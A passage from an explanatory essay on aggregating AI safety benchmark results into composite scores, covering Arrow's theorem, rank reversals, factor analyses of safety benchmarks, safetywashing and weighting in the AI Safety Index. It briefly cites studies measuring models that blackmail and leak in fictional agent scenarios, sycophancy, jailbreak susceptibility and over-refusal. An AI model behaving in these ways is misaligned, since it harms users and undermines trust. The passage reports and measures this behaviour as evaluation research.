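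The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that Arrow's independence condition keeps the list of candidates fixed and changes the voters' opinions of them. This differs from a ban on rank reversals, though the two are easy to confuse. In the invented table, if Hazel's results got worse and it fell to third on honesty and bias, Elm would move up to second in both and overtake Fir on average rank, even though Elm and Fir had kept the same order in every domain. Zhang and Hardt's version of the condition also covers adding and removing models, which is how leaderboards usually change.

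How much the theorem matters for safety scores depends on whether its conditions make sense for domains. Non-dictatorship is justified when the voters are people, because each person has a right to a say, but that reason doesn't apply to domains. An evaluator could reasonably rank models by how much they help with biological weapons and use the other domains only to break ties.

The requirement that a method handle every combination of rankings is also open to question. Arrow imposed it because people have to agree on a voting rule before they know how everyone will vote. He accepted that it is too strong when some preferences can't occur, for example when selfish people divide a pie and nobody wants a smaller slice. Gordienko and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks, where measures such as speed and accuracy are systematically related. But Arrow's reason partly applies to an annual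 scorecard, because its publisher wants a method that will still work for models nobody has built yet.

The most important assumption in Arrow's theorem is that the rule uses only rankings. Arrow thought it meaningless to add one person's utility to another's, so he left out how strongly people prefer one option to another. But the economist Amartya Sen concluded from the theorem that good social decisions need more information than rankings contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* adds that using only rankings is easier to justify in a voting method than in an evaluation of which outcome is better. A safety score is an evaluation, so if the evaluator knows that one model fails ten times as often as another, Arrow's theorem is no reason to ignore that difference.

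Grades can also avoid the problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A reviewer's D+ for Meta's governance doesn't depend on the other companies. Converting such grades to ranks would discard the information that keeps the comparison of two companies independent of a third.

### How often do real benchmarks misbehave?

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how common they are. Gordienko and colleagues looked for them in results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used data from Stanford's HELM project on 23 language models, treated measures such as accuracy and response time as the voters, and ranked the models separately in each subject.

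Majority cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count is less alarming than it sounds, because a subject was included if any three of the six measures produced a cycle among any three of the 22 models. There are 20 ways to choose three measures and 1,540 ways to choose three models, so each subject had about 30,000 chances to produce a cycle.

The search for rank reversals was narrower. For each subject, the researchers took the 15 most accurate models, ranked them by their average place on accuracy, time and answer length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least two of the original 15 swapped places. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth when the researchers added Llama 2. Llama 2 was the least accurate model and came last overall, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5.

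Cycles are much rarer in a typical comparison than the figure of 51 suggests. The researchers also tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of measures in all 57 subjects, or 198,702 combinations. Pairwise majority produced a consistent ranking in 93.65% of them, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes.

That average flatters pairwise majority, though. Four of the six measures in this test were versions of accuracy that differed mainly in how strictly they matched the wording of an answer. And 35 of the 83 sets contained only three models, where even random rankings usually avoid cycles. The results for sets of three measures show how much the choice matters:

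| Measures | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy and one measure of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One version of accuracy and two measures of efficiency | 80.84% |

Safety scorecards combine things as different as watermarking and whistleblowing, so they are closer to the table's last row than its first. Longer lists also make cycles more likely. For the one set of nine models, which is also the number of companies in the AI Safety Index, majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 80% of cases with three measures and 58% with four. Four measures can also split two against two, and these ties can prevent a consistent ranking even without a full cycle.

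Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that guarantee a consistent majority ranking, the first two only when the number of measures is odd:

- The models fit on a line so that each measure has one favourite point and gets worse in both directions (single-peaked rankings).
- Every group of models splits into a better part and a worse part, and each measure keeps the two parts separate, though measures may disagree about which part is better (group-separable rankings).
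- Any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

The line in the first pattern could run from the most cautious model to the least cautious. The most cautious models might do best on a test of harmful answers, the least cautious on a test of needless refusals, and those in between on a test of useful safety advice. At least one of the three patterns held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and measures.

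If none of them holds, the researchers recommend this procedure:

1. Check the majority comparisons directly, and publish the ranking if they are consistent.
2. If they aren't, check whether one model still beats every other.
3. If no model does, publish a shortlist. This is the smallest group in which every member beats every model outside it, together with the conflicting results inside the group. The user can then choose from the list by whatever matters most for their purpose.

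They tried this on OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests, comparing seven methods on accuracy and two measures of computing time. Of 80 datasets, 40 gave a full ranking. No full ranking existed for the other 40, but 21 of them gave a single winner and 18 gave a shortlist shorter than the original list. The procedure therefore narrowed users' choices on all but one dataset.

Even a consistent ranking can change with the sample of questions. The researchers repeatedly drew new samples from the original MMLU questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length. The original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the whole order stayed the same in only 75.6%. These figures cover only the cases that had a consistent ranking before resampling.

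Zhang and Hardt are more pessimistic. They measured the diversity and sensitivity of 18 benchmarks. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between a benchmark's tasks. Sensitivity is how far the final ranking can move after a change that shouldn't matter. For the eleven benchmarks that combine ranks, they started with the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for those whose addition would most reorder the top fifth. For the seven that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones, which brings the models' scores on that task closer together but should not change their order.

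More diverse benchmarks were also more sensitive. When sensitivity was measured by how many pairs of models swapped places, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that combine ranks. The researchers think missing results, which they had to estimate, may have weakened the second correlation. In more than half of the rank-based benchmarks, some model could move at least half of the available places. However, seven of the eleven cover only 26 models, so the top fifth is about five models and half of the available places is two. The search also looked for the worst case, which ordinary additions to a leaderboard may not produce.

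The two papers are compatible. Combining rankings works well when the tests mostly agree, and Gordienko and colleagues also found that agreement between measures made their three patterns more likely. Zhang and Hardt point out that anyone can build a perfectly stable benchmark by copying one task many times. But people build composite safety scores because they expect to learn different things from different domains. If the domains differ, using ranks won't make the result stable.

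### The deprivation index as a points rule

England's deprivation index also combines ranks, converting each neighbourhood's rank in a domain into points before adding them up. The Borda count does the same, but with an equal difference in points between consecutive ranks. The index uses a curve, so that difference depends on the rank and on how many items there are.

If we apply the formula to nine companies, and give the most points to the least safe, we get:

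| Place, from safest to least safe | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 2.7 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 18.3 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 48.3 | 100 |

The step from eighth to ninth is worth 51.7 points, more than the 45.6 points between first and eighth. A company that narrowly came last in one domain would be penalized more for that one place than for falling from first to eighth in another domain of equal weight.

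With 33,755 neighbourhoods, the last step in rank adds only about 0.05 points. Including one more neighbourhood therefore changes any other neighbourhood's score in a domain by at most that much, and usually by far less. It can make two neighbourhoods swap places only if their totals were already almost equal.

With nine companies, one newcomer can change the order completely. Suppose eight companies include K, which is the least safe on misuse and the safest on privacy, and L, which is second from last on both. The two domains have equal weight. A ninth company then joins that is the least safe in both domains:

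| | Points for misuse | Points for privacy | Average (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, among eight companies | 100 | 3.0 | 51.5 |
| L, among eight companies | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| K, among nine companies | 48.3 | 2.7 | 25.5 |
| L, among nine companies | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 |

L ranks as safer than K among eight companies, but adding a ninth reverses their order, even though neither has changed and the newcomer is worse than both in both domains. This happens because the newcomer takes over last place on misuse, which halves K's points there.

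Equal steps would prevent this reversal, since a newcomer that is last everywhere doesn't change any other rank, but they don't prevent reversals in general. For example, if we convert the letter grades in the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index to ranks in each domain, and give tied companies the average of the places they share, Z.ai and xAI tie with an average rank of 6.42. Removing DeepSeek puts xAI ahead, by 6.08 to 6.17. Removing Alibaba Cloud instead puts Z.ai ahead, by 5.83 to 5.92. The institute's scores for the two companies, 0.88 and 0.65, would not change in either case, because its reviewers grade against absolute standards.

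### What ranks leave out

Ranking discards the size of the gap between models. On HELM Safety, Qwen3.6 Max leads GPT-5.5 by 0.01 and DeepSeek V4 Pro leads Mistral Large by 0.13, but each lead counts as one place. A difference that could easily be due to chance therefore counts as much as one that probably isn't.

Z.ai and xAI show how this can change an overall result. xAI has the higher published grade in risk assessment (D- against F) and safety frameworks (D against D-), and Z.ai has the higher grade in current harms (C- against F). They tie in the other three domains. Pairwise majority therefore ranks xAI above Z.ai by two domains to one, although Z.ai's lead is 1.7 grade points and xAI's two leads total 1.0. If we compare all nine companies this way, xAI rises from seventh to joint fifth with Alibaba Cloud, and Z.ai falls from fifth to seventh.

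If the domains count equally, Z.ai scores higher than xAI on any scale that gives more points for better grades. xAI's leads run from F to D- and from D- to D, which add up to the distance from F to D. Z.ai's lead is larger, running from F to C-. Pairwise majority ignores the size of each lead, so xAI would still win if Z.ai had an A+ for current harms.

Ranks also don't show how good the top company is. Anthropic and OpenAI share first place for existential safety with a D+, while Anthropic ranks first for information sharing with a B+.

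### Mixing ordinal and cardinal information

An evaluator with both letter grades and failure rates can combine them without turning everything into ranks or everything into scores. Jansen and colleagues developed a method that uses the size of differences where it is meaningful, as with failure rates, and only the order elsewhere, as with letter grades. The method considers every way of assigning overall values to results that respects this information. One system dominates another if its expected value is at least as high under every such assignment. If different assignments give different winners, the method leaves the pair unranked.

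In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) count one improvement as at least as large as another if its difference is at least as big on every cardinal measure and if, on every ordinal measure, it starts at or below the other and ends at or above it. A rise from grade C to grade A is therefore at least as large as a rise from B to A, whatever numbers the grades stand for.

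For example, suppose evaluators test models X and Y in two equally common settings, and measure the share of attacks they resist and a reviewer's grade for honesty:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80%, A | 40%, C |
| Work as an agent | 85%, B | 95%, A |

Y does better than X in agent work on both measures, but X's lead in chat is larger on both. On attacks, X leads by 40 points in chat and Y leads by 10 in agent work. On honesty, X's lead in chat runs from C to A, which includes Y's lead in agent work, from B to A. X therefore dominates Y overall, and nobody has to decide how many points a grade is worth or how to weigh grades against attacks. If X's grade in chat were a B, its lead there would run from C to B, and the letters don't show whether that step is larger than the one from B to A. X and Y would then be unranked.

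The comparison of X and Y uses only their own results, so adding a third model can't reverse it. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because the method uses more information than rankings and doesn't always rank every pair of models. The method requires results from different settings to be comparable. In the example, 10 percentage points must mean the same in chat as in agent work, which is doubtful if the attacks in one setting are much harder.

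*Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* uses this kind of dominance to shortlist the systems that no other system strictly dominates. Garces Arias and colleagues used this method to test whether human-written text belongs on the shortlist when compared with five ways of generating text from a language model. They collected six continuations for each of 50 prompts and combined one automatic score, which they treated as cardinal, with ratings from 1 to 5 by two people. The human text made the shortlist, and the result was statistically significant.

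The evidence is modest. Two of the paper's authors rated the texts, although they didn't know where each text came from. The result would stop being significant if more than one of the 50 prompts came from a different population than the researchers assumed. The automatic score also combines three measures, so the method avoided weighting that score against the ratings but still relied on the choices made in combining those measures.

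The method adds less for a scorecard of companies. It can rank more systems than dominance can because it balances a system's results in one setting against its results in another, but the AI Safety Index publishes only one set of six letter grades per company. With one set each, the method ranks two companies only if one is at least as good as the other in every domain. It would therefore order the same 31 of the 36 pairs that dominance already orders, and leave Z.ai and xAI unranked against each other.

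## Do the domains measure one thing, and does capability belong among them?

If every safety domain reflected the same underlying quality, a composite would be easy to defend. Each domain's result would be that quality plus some error, averaging would cancel much of the error, and most sensible weights would give nearly the same ranking. Majority comparisons would also rarely form cycles. School exams work roughly like this. Few people worry about whether a question is worth two marks or three, because the same pupils tend to do well on every question.

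A composite score doesn't have to measure one thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the APGAR score for newborn babies, which adds up five distinct signs that need not be correlated. Similarly, England's deprivation index uses factor analysis within some of its seven domains but not to combine them. But if the domains measure different things, the designer can't justify the weights from the data and needs another reason for them, such as how much harm each kind of failure does.

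### Testing for a single quality

The simplest test is to compare the rankings that two benchmarks produce. A rank correlation of 1 means they order the models identically, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Factor analysis can show how many hidden variables are needed to explain the correlations among all the benchmarks.

Item response models allow a third test, which uses the answers to individual questions. Desai and colleagues fitted one ability per model across two benchmarks, then a separate ability per model on each benchmark, and checked which version better predicted answers they had held back. If separate abilities predict no better, the two benchmarks can be treated as one.

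The results of all three tests depend on which models are in the sample. In a group of toddlers and adults, height correlates with vocabulary, but among adults alone it hardly does. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Some of its data cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

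The case for a single scale is strongest for capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index uses much the same curve as Hofmann and colleagues, but fits it to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly the score changes with capability around that point.

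The slope matters because the same improvement can look large on one benchmark and small on another. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on this scale. A model that rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. In a plain average, the ARC-AGI rise would count more than twice as much as the WeirdML rise, while on the fitted scale both correspond to the same ten points.

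Models also don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. On the Risk Index, a missing test changed Qwen's average and possibly its rank. Epoch AI estimates a model's capability from whatever results exist, but requires at least four that are neither very high nor very low. It publishes a 90% credible interval with each estimate, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that fix the scale.

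The case for a single scale is that capability benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second component, which barely stands out from noise, separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Anthropic's were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and maths.

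The dominant component may arise because models have one general ability that helps with everything, or because developers are improving many separate abilities at once to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases, but in the second, the correlation between scores could weaken as soon as developers' priorities diverge. Epoch AI now also publishes separate scores for software engineering and maths.

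Agreement is weaker when the models are more alike. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, which sorts the questions from 54 benchmarks by subject and skill. Among the 15 open-weight models the paper compared, 31 of 105 pairs (29.5%) swapped order between Science and Art & Sports. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half would have swapped. Some of the swaps are probably due to chance, but the median model still ranked five places higher in its best subject than in its worst.

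### Safety benchmarks disagree more

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for a similar common scale in eight safety benchmarks. They tested 192 models and had complete enough results for 134 of them to run a factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What scores the answers |
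|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-comparison model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

Epoch AI's main component also explains only about half the variation in capability scores, so the 47% is not a problem in itself, although the methods differ and the two figures are only roughly comparable. The remaining variation is mostly noise for capability, but for safety a second factor explains another 22 percentage points. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

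Some of the benchmarks are negatively correlated. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless questions that look harmful.

The three factors may partly reflect the scoring methods. The methods in the last column of the table divide the benchmarks exactly as the factors do, and Do-Not-Answer, a test of refusing harmful requests, is grouped with TruthfulQA instead of the other refusal tests. Desai and colleagues found that sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a topic did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). But scoring methods can't explain the conflict over refusals, because language models score the benchmarks on both sides. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't clearly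 settle whether there are two factors or three.

Desai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 53 models and 48 benchmarks, after dropping eight others that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. Benchmarks for the same capability usually ranked the models similarly, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. They found the same pattern in models released before and after October 2024. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so they don't conclude that the tests are bad.

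*DeepSight* (2026) tested 14 models for severe risks, and no model came first on more than two dimensions.

A single scale fitted to all the domains would fail on refusals, because such a scale works only if a better model does better on every test. Evaluators could fit a separate scale for refusal strictness, but the highest score would go to a model that refuses everything, which would not be the safest model in any useful sense.

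### Where one ranking nearly works

Results look more uniform within a narrow area. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) ran a factor analysis on MultiJail, a benchmark of harmful requests, and found one dominant factor. It concludes that models refuse different kinds of harmful requests mainly through a shared mechanism.

Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, asked five open-weight models for help with seven kinds of harm, from human trafficking to surveillance, and measured how often they complied. The models' rankings in the seven domains had a mean correlation of 0.68, and all 21 pairs of domains were positively correlated. Llama 3.3 was the safest overall, complying with 16.0% of requests, and Mistral Nemo was the least safe, complying with 57.4%.

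Five models is a very small sample. Bugaud puts the probability of 21 positive correlations arising by chance at less than one in two million, but that calculation treats the correlations as independent when they all come from the same seven rankings. Friedman's test, which is designed for agreement among several rankings, gives a probability of roughly 1 in 2,300 that a mean correlation of at least 0.68 would arise by chance. The agreement on these five models is therefore probably real, but the rankings might agree less on another five.

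*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. The correlation between a benchmark for recognising danger and another for refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 with seven models but +0.02 with 18.

Even if Bugaud's ranking holds, it is a poor guide to how safe a model is for a particular use. Llama 3.3 complied with none of the requests about environmental crime but with 52% of those about surveillance. Across all the results, the domain explained 36% of the variation and the model only 15%. One score could put these five models in a reasonable order, but it couldn't be used to predict how often a model would help with surveillance.

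Bugaud then repeated the study on five closed models through a GitHub coding product, which may add its own filters. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Four of the five models had zero compliance on trafficking, corruption, elections and environmental crime, so those domains barely distinguished the models. Science fraud and surveillance again had the highest compliance rates.

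### "Safetywashing" and later studies

A safety benchmark can also measure capability by accident. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this was. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated its rank correlation with results on safety benchmarks. A positive figure means that more capable models did better on safety:

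| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists attacks on its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventures | −0.50 |
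| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Knows less that could help make weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 0.675, so TruthfulQA was more strongly correlated with general capability than two capability benchmarks typically were with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured capability. A developer could score higher on these by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

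The choice of metric can decide whether this happens. Two common measures of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had correlations with accuracy of 0.96 and 0.20 on the same questions. The first was the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy itself. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would have one too.

Later studies support the warning but not a general rule about whether capable models are safer. Wang and colleagues combined two knowledge tests into a capability score, which had a correlation of 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they enlarged the sample from 21 models to 40, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty is wide enough that this change may be due to chance.

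Other recent results are also close to zero. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their user ratings. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which uses human-rights scenarios, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

Some individual benchmarks still have the problem that Ren and colleagues described. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test that makes up a fifth of HELM Safety, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell, but a model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

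*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found a similar split among scores from a language-model judge. The judge's scores for "concerning" behaviour separated safe models from ones whose safeguards had been removed, while its scores for "bizarre" behaviour mostly reflected model size.

### Is capability a merit or a hazard?

Even a perfect measure of capability would not settle whether more capability should raise or lower the score. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents but could do more harm if misused.

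The invented models Ash, Birch and Cedar show how much the choice matters. Their scaled scores for capability were 1, 0.5 and 0, and their scores for robustness and honesty stay as before:

| How capability counts | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a merit, one third of the weight | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.00 | Ash, Birch, Cedar |
| Not at all | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.00 | Birch, Ash, Cedar |
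| As a hazard, one third of the weight | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.33 | Birch, Ash, Cedar |
| As a hazard, half of the weight | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Birch, Cedar, Ash |

Ash comes first only if capability counts as a merit. In the last row it falls behind Cedar, even though Cedar is easier to trick and less honest. Ash no longer dominates Cedar once capability counts as a hazard, because Cedar then does better in that domain.

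Adding or subtracting capability is a poor way to represent either effect. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from each of two models, and the weaker model provides it 200 times and the stronger one 50 times. If each answer from the weaker model does one unit of damage and each answer from the stronger model does ten, the totals are 200 and 500 units. If the stronger model's answers do only two units each, its total is 100 and it is the safer model. The two totals are equal when the stronger model's answers do four units each.

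Capability therefore multiplies the harm from a failure. If a model's safeguards never failed, its dangerous knowledge would do no harm through misuse, yet a composite that subtracted capability would still lower its score. With open-weight models, however, users can remove the safeguards, and capability then matters much more than how often the model originally refused.

Ignoring capability can also make an incompetent model look safe. On AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks, an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89 out of 1) but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its AgentHarm score alone doesn't show how much of the credit came from refusing and how much from failing.

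### When should a problem count twice?

McLennan and colleagues, who designed the deprivation index, accept double counting between domains because they treat deprivation as cumulative, but they try to avoid it within a domain. For example, a person who receives two benefits should count only once as income deprived. They can't always prevent such overlap, since the same pupil may be persistently absent and get poor exam results.

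The rule within domains suits safety benchmarks well. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used test whether models refuse harmful requests, and one tests whether they refuse harmless ones (over-refusal). Suppose a developer makes a model more cautious, and it gains 10 points on each of the five refusal tests, loses 40 on the over-refusal test, and scores the same on the other two. The plain average of all eight still rises by 1.25 points. If we first average the five refusal tests into one domain, and give it the same weight as each of over-refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm, the composite falls by 7.5 points.

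A high correlation alone doesn't justify merging two domains. Bad housing and bad health often occur together, but curing the illness wouldn't repair the house. The same test applies to safety: would fixing one failure leave the other harm in place? If an attacker hijacks an AI agent and the agent then lies about what happened, both failures should count, because making the agent honest would not stop the hijacking. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench mostly measure the same willingness to help with harmful requests, so they should share one domain's weight.

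An evaluator can unintentionally count capability twice in a composite. If they give capability its own domain and also include TruthfulQA and BBQ, capability will probably influence the ranking more than its stated weight suggests.

### Inside the score or beside it?

There is a reasonable case for including capability. A system that misreads a medical record can hurt someone even when nobody attacks it or intends harm. Leaving out capability also rewards systems that refuse too much. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a shift from defining safety as refusal to also crediting helpful responses, such as an explanation of why the model can't do what the user asked.

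But general capability is a crude measure of those benefits. It rises with almost every new generation of models, so a composite that counted it as a merit would tend to rise too, even if models became no more honest and no harder to attack. If the composite counted it as a hazard, nearly every new model would look worse. Some users also need capability counted as a merit and others as a hazard. A hospital choosing a model to summarise records wants a competent one, while an official worried about biological weapons has reason to look harder at the most capable models.

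Reporting capability in a separate column lets both use the same table. It also lets readers compare the safety of models with similar capability. Differences in safety scores between such models are less likely to be safetywashing. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability could differ considerably in safety, depending on which company made them.

A domain can still include the competence that prevents the harm it covers. Evaluators could count errors in summaries of medical records, or harmless questions that a model wrongly refuses, because these failures affect users directly. They also need to measure dangerous knowledge separately, since a general capability score doesn't show whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

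## How far do the weights decide who looks safest?

After choosing the domains, an evaluator has to decide how much each one counts. The weights in a weighted sum work as exchange rates between domains, even though they look like statements of importance. If two domains have weights w₁ and w₂, a model that loses one point in the first must gain w₁/w₂ points in the second to keep the same composite score.

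The exchange rate also depends on how the evaluator scales each domain. Ash, Birch and Cedar had equal weights, but their ability scores covered a range of 12 points and their attack success rates a range of 40 percentage points. After min-max normalisation, one extra point of ability therefore offset a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the attack success rate. If attacks on Cedar had succeeded 90% of the time instead of 50%, one point would have offset a rise of 6.7 percentage points, even though the weights would still have been equal.

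### Importance and exchange rates

*Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) calls the usual practice inconsistent for this reason. It cites OECD guidance from 2003 that tells designers to give more weight to more significant components. But an exchange rate depends on the units of measurement, while a domain's importance does not. Someone who thinks robustness matters more than capability hasn't decided how many successful attacks they would accept for one more point of capability. *Step 6* (2019), a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also says that weights in an average are trade-offs, not measures of importance.

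According to Munda and Nardo, only one method gives weights an unambiguous meaning in a weighted sum. The evaluator compares two items that differ in two domains and adjusts one score until the items seem equally good. Suppose the evaluator decides that a model that resists 90% of attacks and is honest in 70% of tests is as safe as one that resists 80% and is honest in 90%. Ten points of robustness are then worth 20 points of honesty, so robustness gets a weight of two thirds and honesty one third. A score with six domains would need five such comparisons.

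Munda and Nardo concede that this is much harder than rating importance, and that it requires interval or ratio scales and scores without uncertainty. AI safety scores rarely meet both conditions. Requiring scores without uncertainty seems too strict, though, because an evaluator who can say only that 10 points of robustness are worth between 10 and 30 points of honesty can still test a range of weights.

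If designers want weights to express importance, Munda and Nardo recommend majority comparisons, in which each domain's weight counts as votes for the company with the better grade. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, xAI has better letter grades than Z.ai in risk assessment and safety frameworks, and Z.ai has a better one in current harms. Z.ai would therefore win only if current harms had more weight than risk assessment and safety frameworks combined.

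A designer who uses equal weights still has to decide what to weight equally. The index weights its six domains equally, so current harms and existential safety each get 16.7% of the total. Weighting its 37 indicators equally would instead give current harms 24% and existential safety 11%.

Equal weights can also count the same information twice. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of 4,576 language models on six benchmarks, two of which had a correlation of 0.96. When the researchers removed one of those two, the leading model fell to fourth, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten. The original leader ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

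### Nominal and effective weights

The designer assigns each domain a nominal weight, but the domain's effective weight, meaning its influence on the ranking, also depends on how much its scores vary and how they correlate with scores in other domains.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administration to count equally. The dean averages the three scores, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. If the three are uncorrelated, publications explain 77.8% of the variance in the average, and teaching and administration explain 11.1% each. (The article prints 1.6% for these two, but the three shares must add up to 100%.)

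Their measure, which they call the main effect, is

S = Var(E(y | x)) / Var(y)

where y is the composite score, x is the score in one domain, and E(y | x) is the average composite among items with a given x. It estimates how much of the variation in the composite would disappear, on average, if every item had the same score in that domain. When the relationship is a straight line, S is the squared correlation between the domain and the composite.

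The dean's problem remains even when every domain has the same variance. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has a main effect of 0.66 and publications have 0.23, so a lecturer could fairly complain that research hardly counts.

Paruolo and colleagues found similar gaps between indicators' weights and their main effects in published rankings. The Sustainable Society Index gave "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" the same weight, but their main effects were 0.64 and 0.06. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights ranged from 11% to 33%, yet all four indicators had main effects of about 0.8. The indicators ranked countries so similarly that the weights were "little more than cosmetic".

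The researchers also calculated which weights would give each indicator its intended influence. For four of the five indices they tried, some of those weights were negative, so no sensible set of weights would have worked.

*AcademiClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks set by students, scores six models on five aspects of safety. The best and worst models are 53 points apart on staying within the permitted workspace, but only 3 to 10 points apart on each of the other four aspects. Even if all five counted equally, the workspace scores could affect the gaps between models' overall scores the most. They could separate two models by up to 10.6 points overall, while the aspect with the smallest gap could separate them by only 0.6.

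This isn't necessarily a fault, because a failure that every model avoids about equally well shouldn't separate them. Rescaling the domains to have the same spread would treat a 3-point gap, which may be due to chance, like a 53-point gap. But a reader who sees "20%" beside each domain will probably assume that each one decides a fifth of the result.

We can apply both ideas to the AI Safety Index by converting its published letters to grade points (B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0 and so on). The third column uses an older psychometric measure of effective weight, which divides the variance of the total among the domains. The last column uses the squared correlation because nine companies are too few to fit a curve.

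| Domain (nominal weight 16.7% each) | Gap between best and worst company, in points | Share of the variance in the total | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 18.9% | 0.89 |
| Current harms | 2.7 | 14.6% | 0.67 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.7 | 17.5% | 0.92 |
| Existential safety | 1.3 | 10.7% | 0.90 |
| Governance | 3.0 | 19.8% | 0.94 |
| Information sharing | 2.6 | 18.5% | 0.98 |

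Existential safety accounts for about 11% of the variance instead of 17%, because no company scores above D+. Its main effect is still high because the three companies that do best in it also do best in the other domains. A high main effect therefore doesn't show that a domain moves companies up or down. Current harms has the lowest main effect because it agrees least with the other domains, which is also why its weight matters most for the order.

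### Reweighting the AI Safety Index

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stay in that order under any weights, apart from ties, because each company's published letter grades are at least as good as the next company's in every domain. For example, if risk assessment had all the weight, the top three would tie with a C+.

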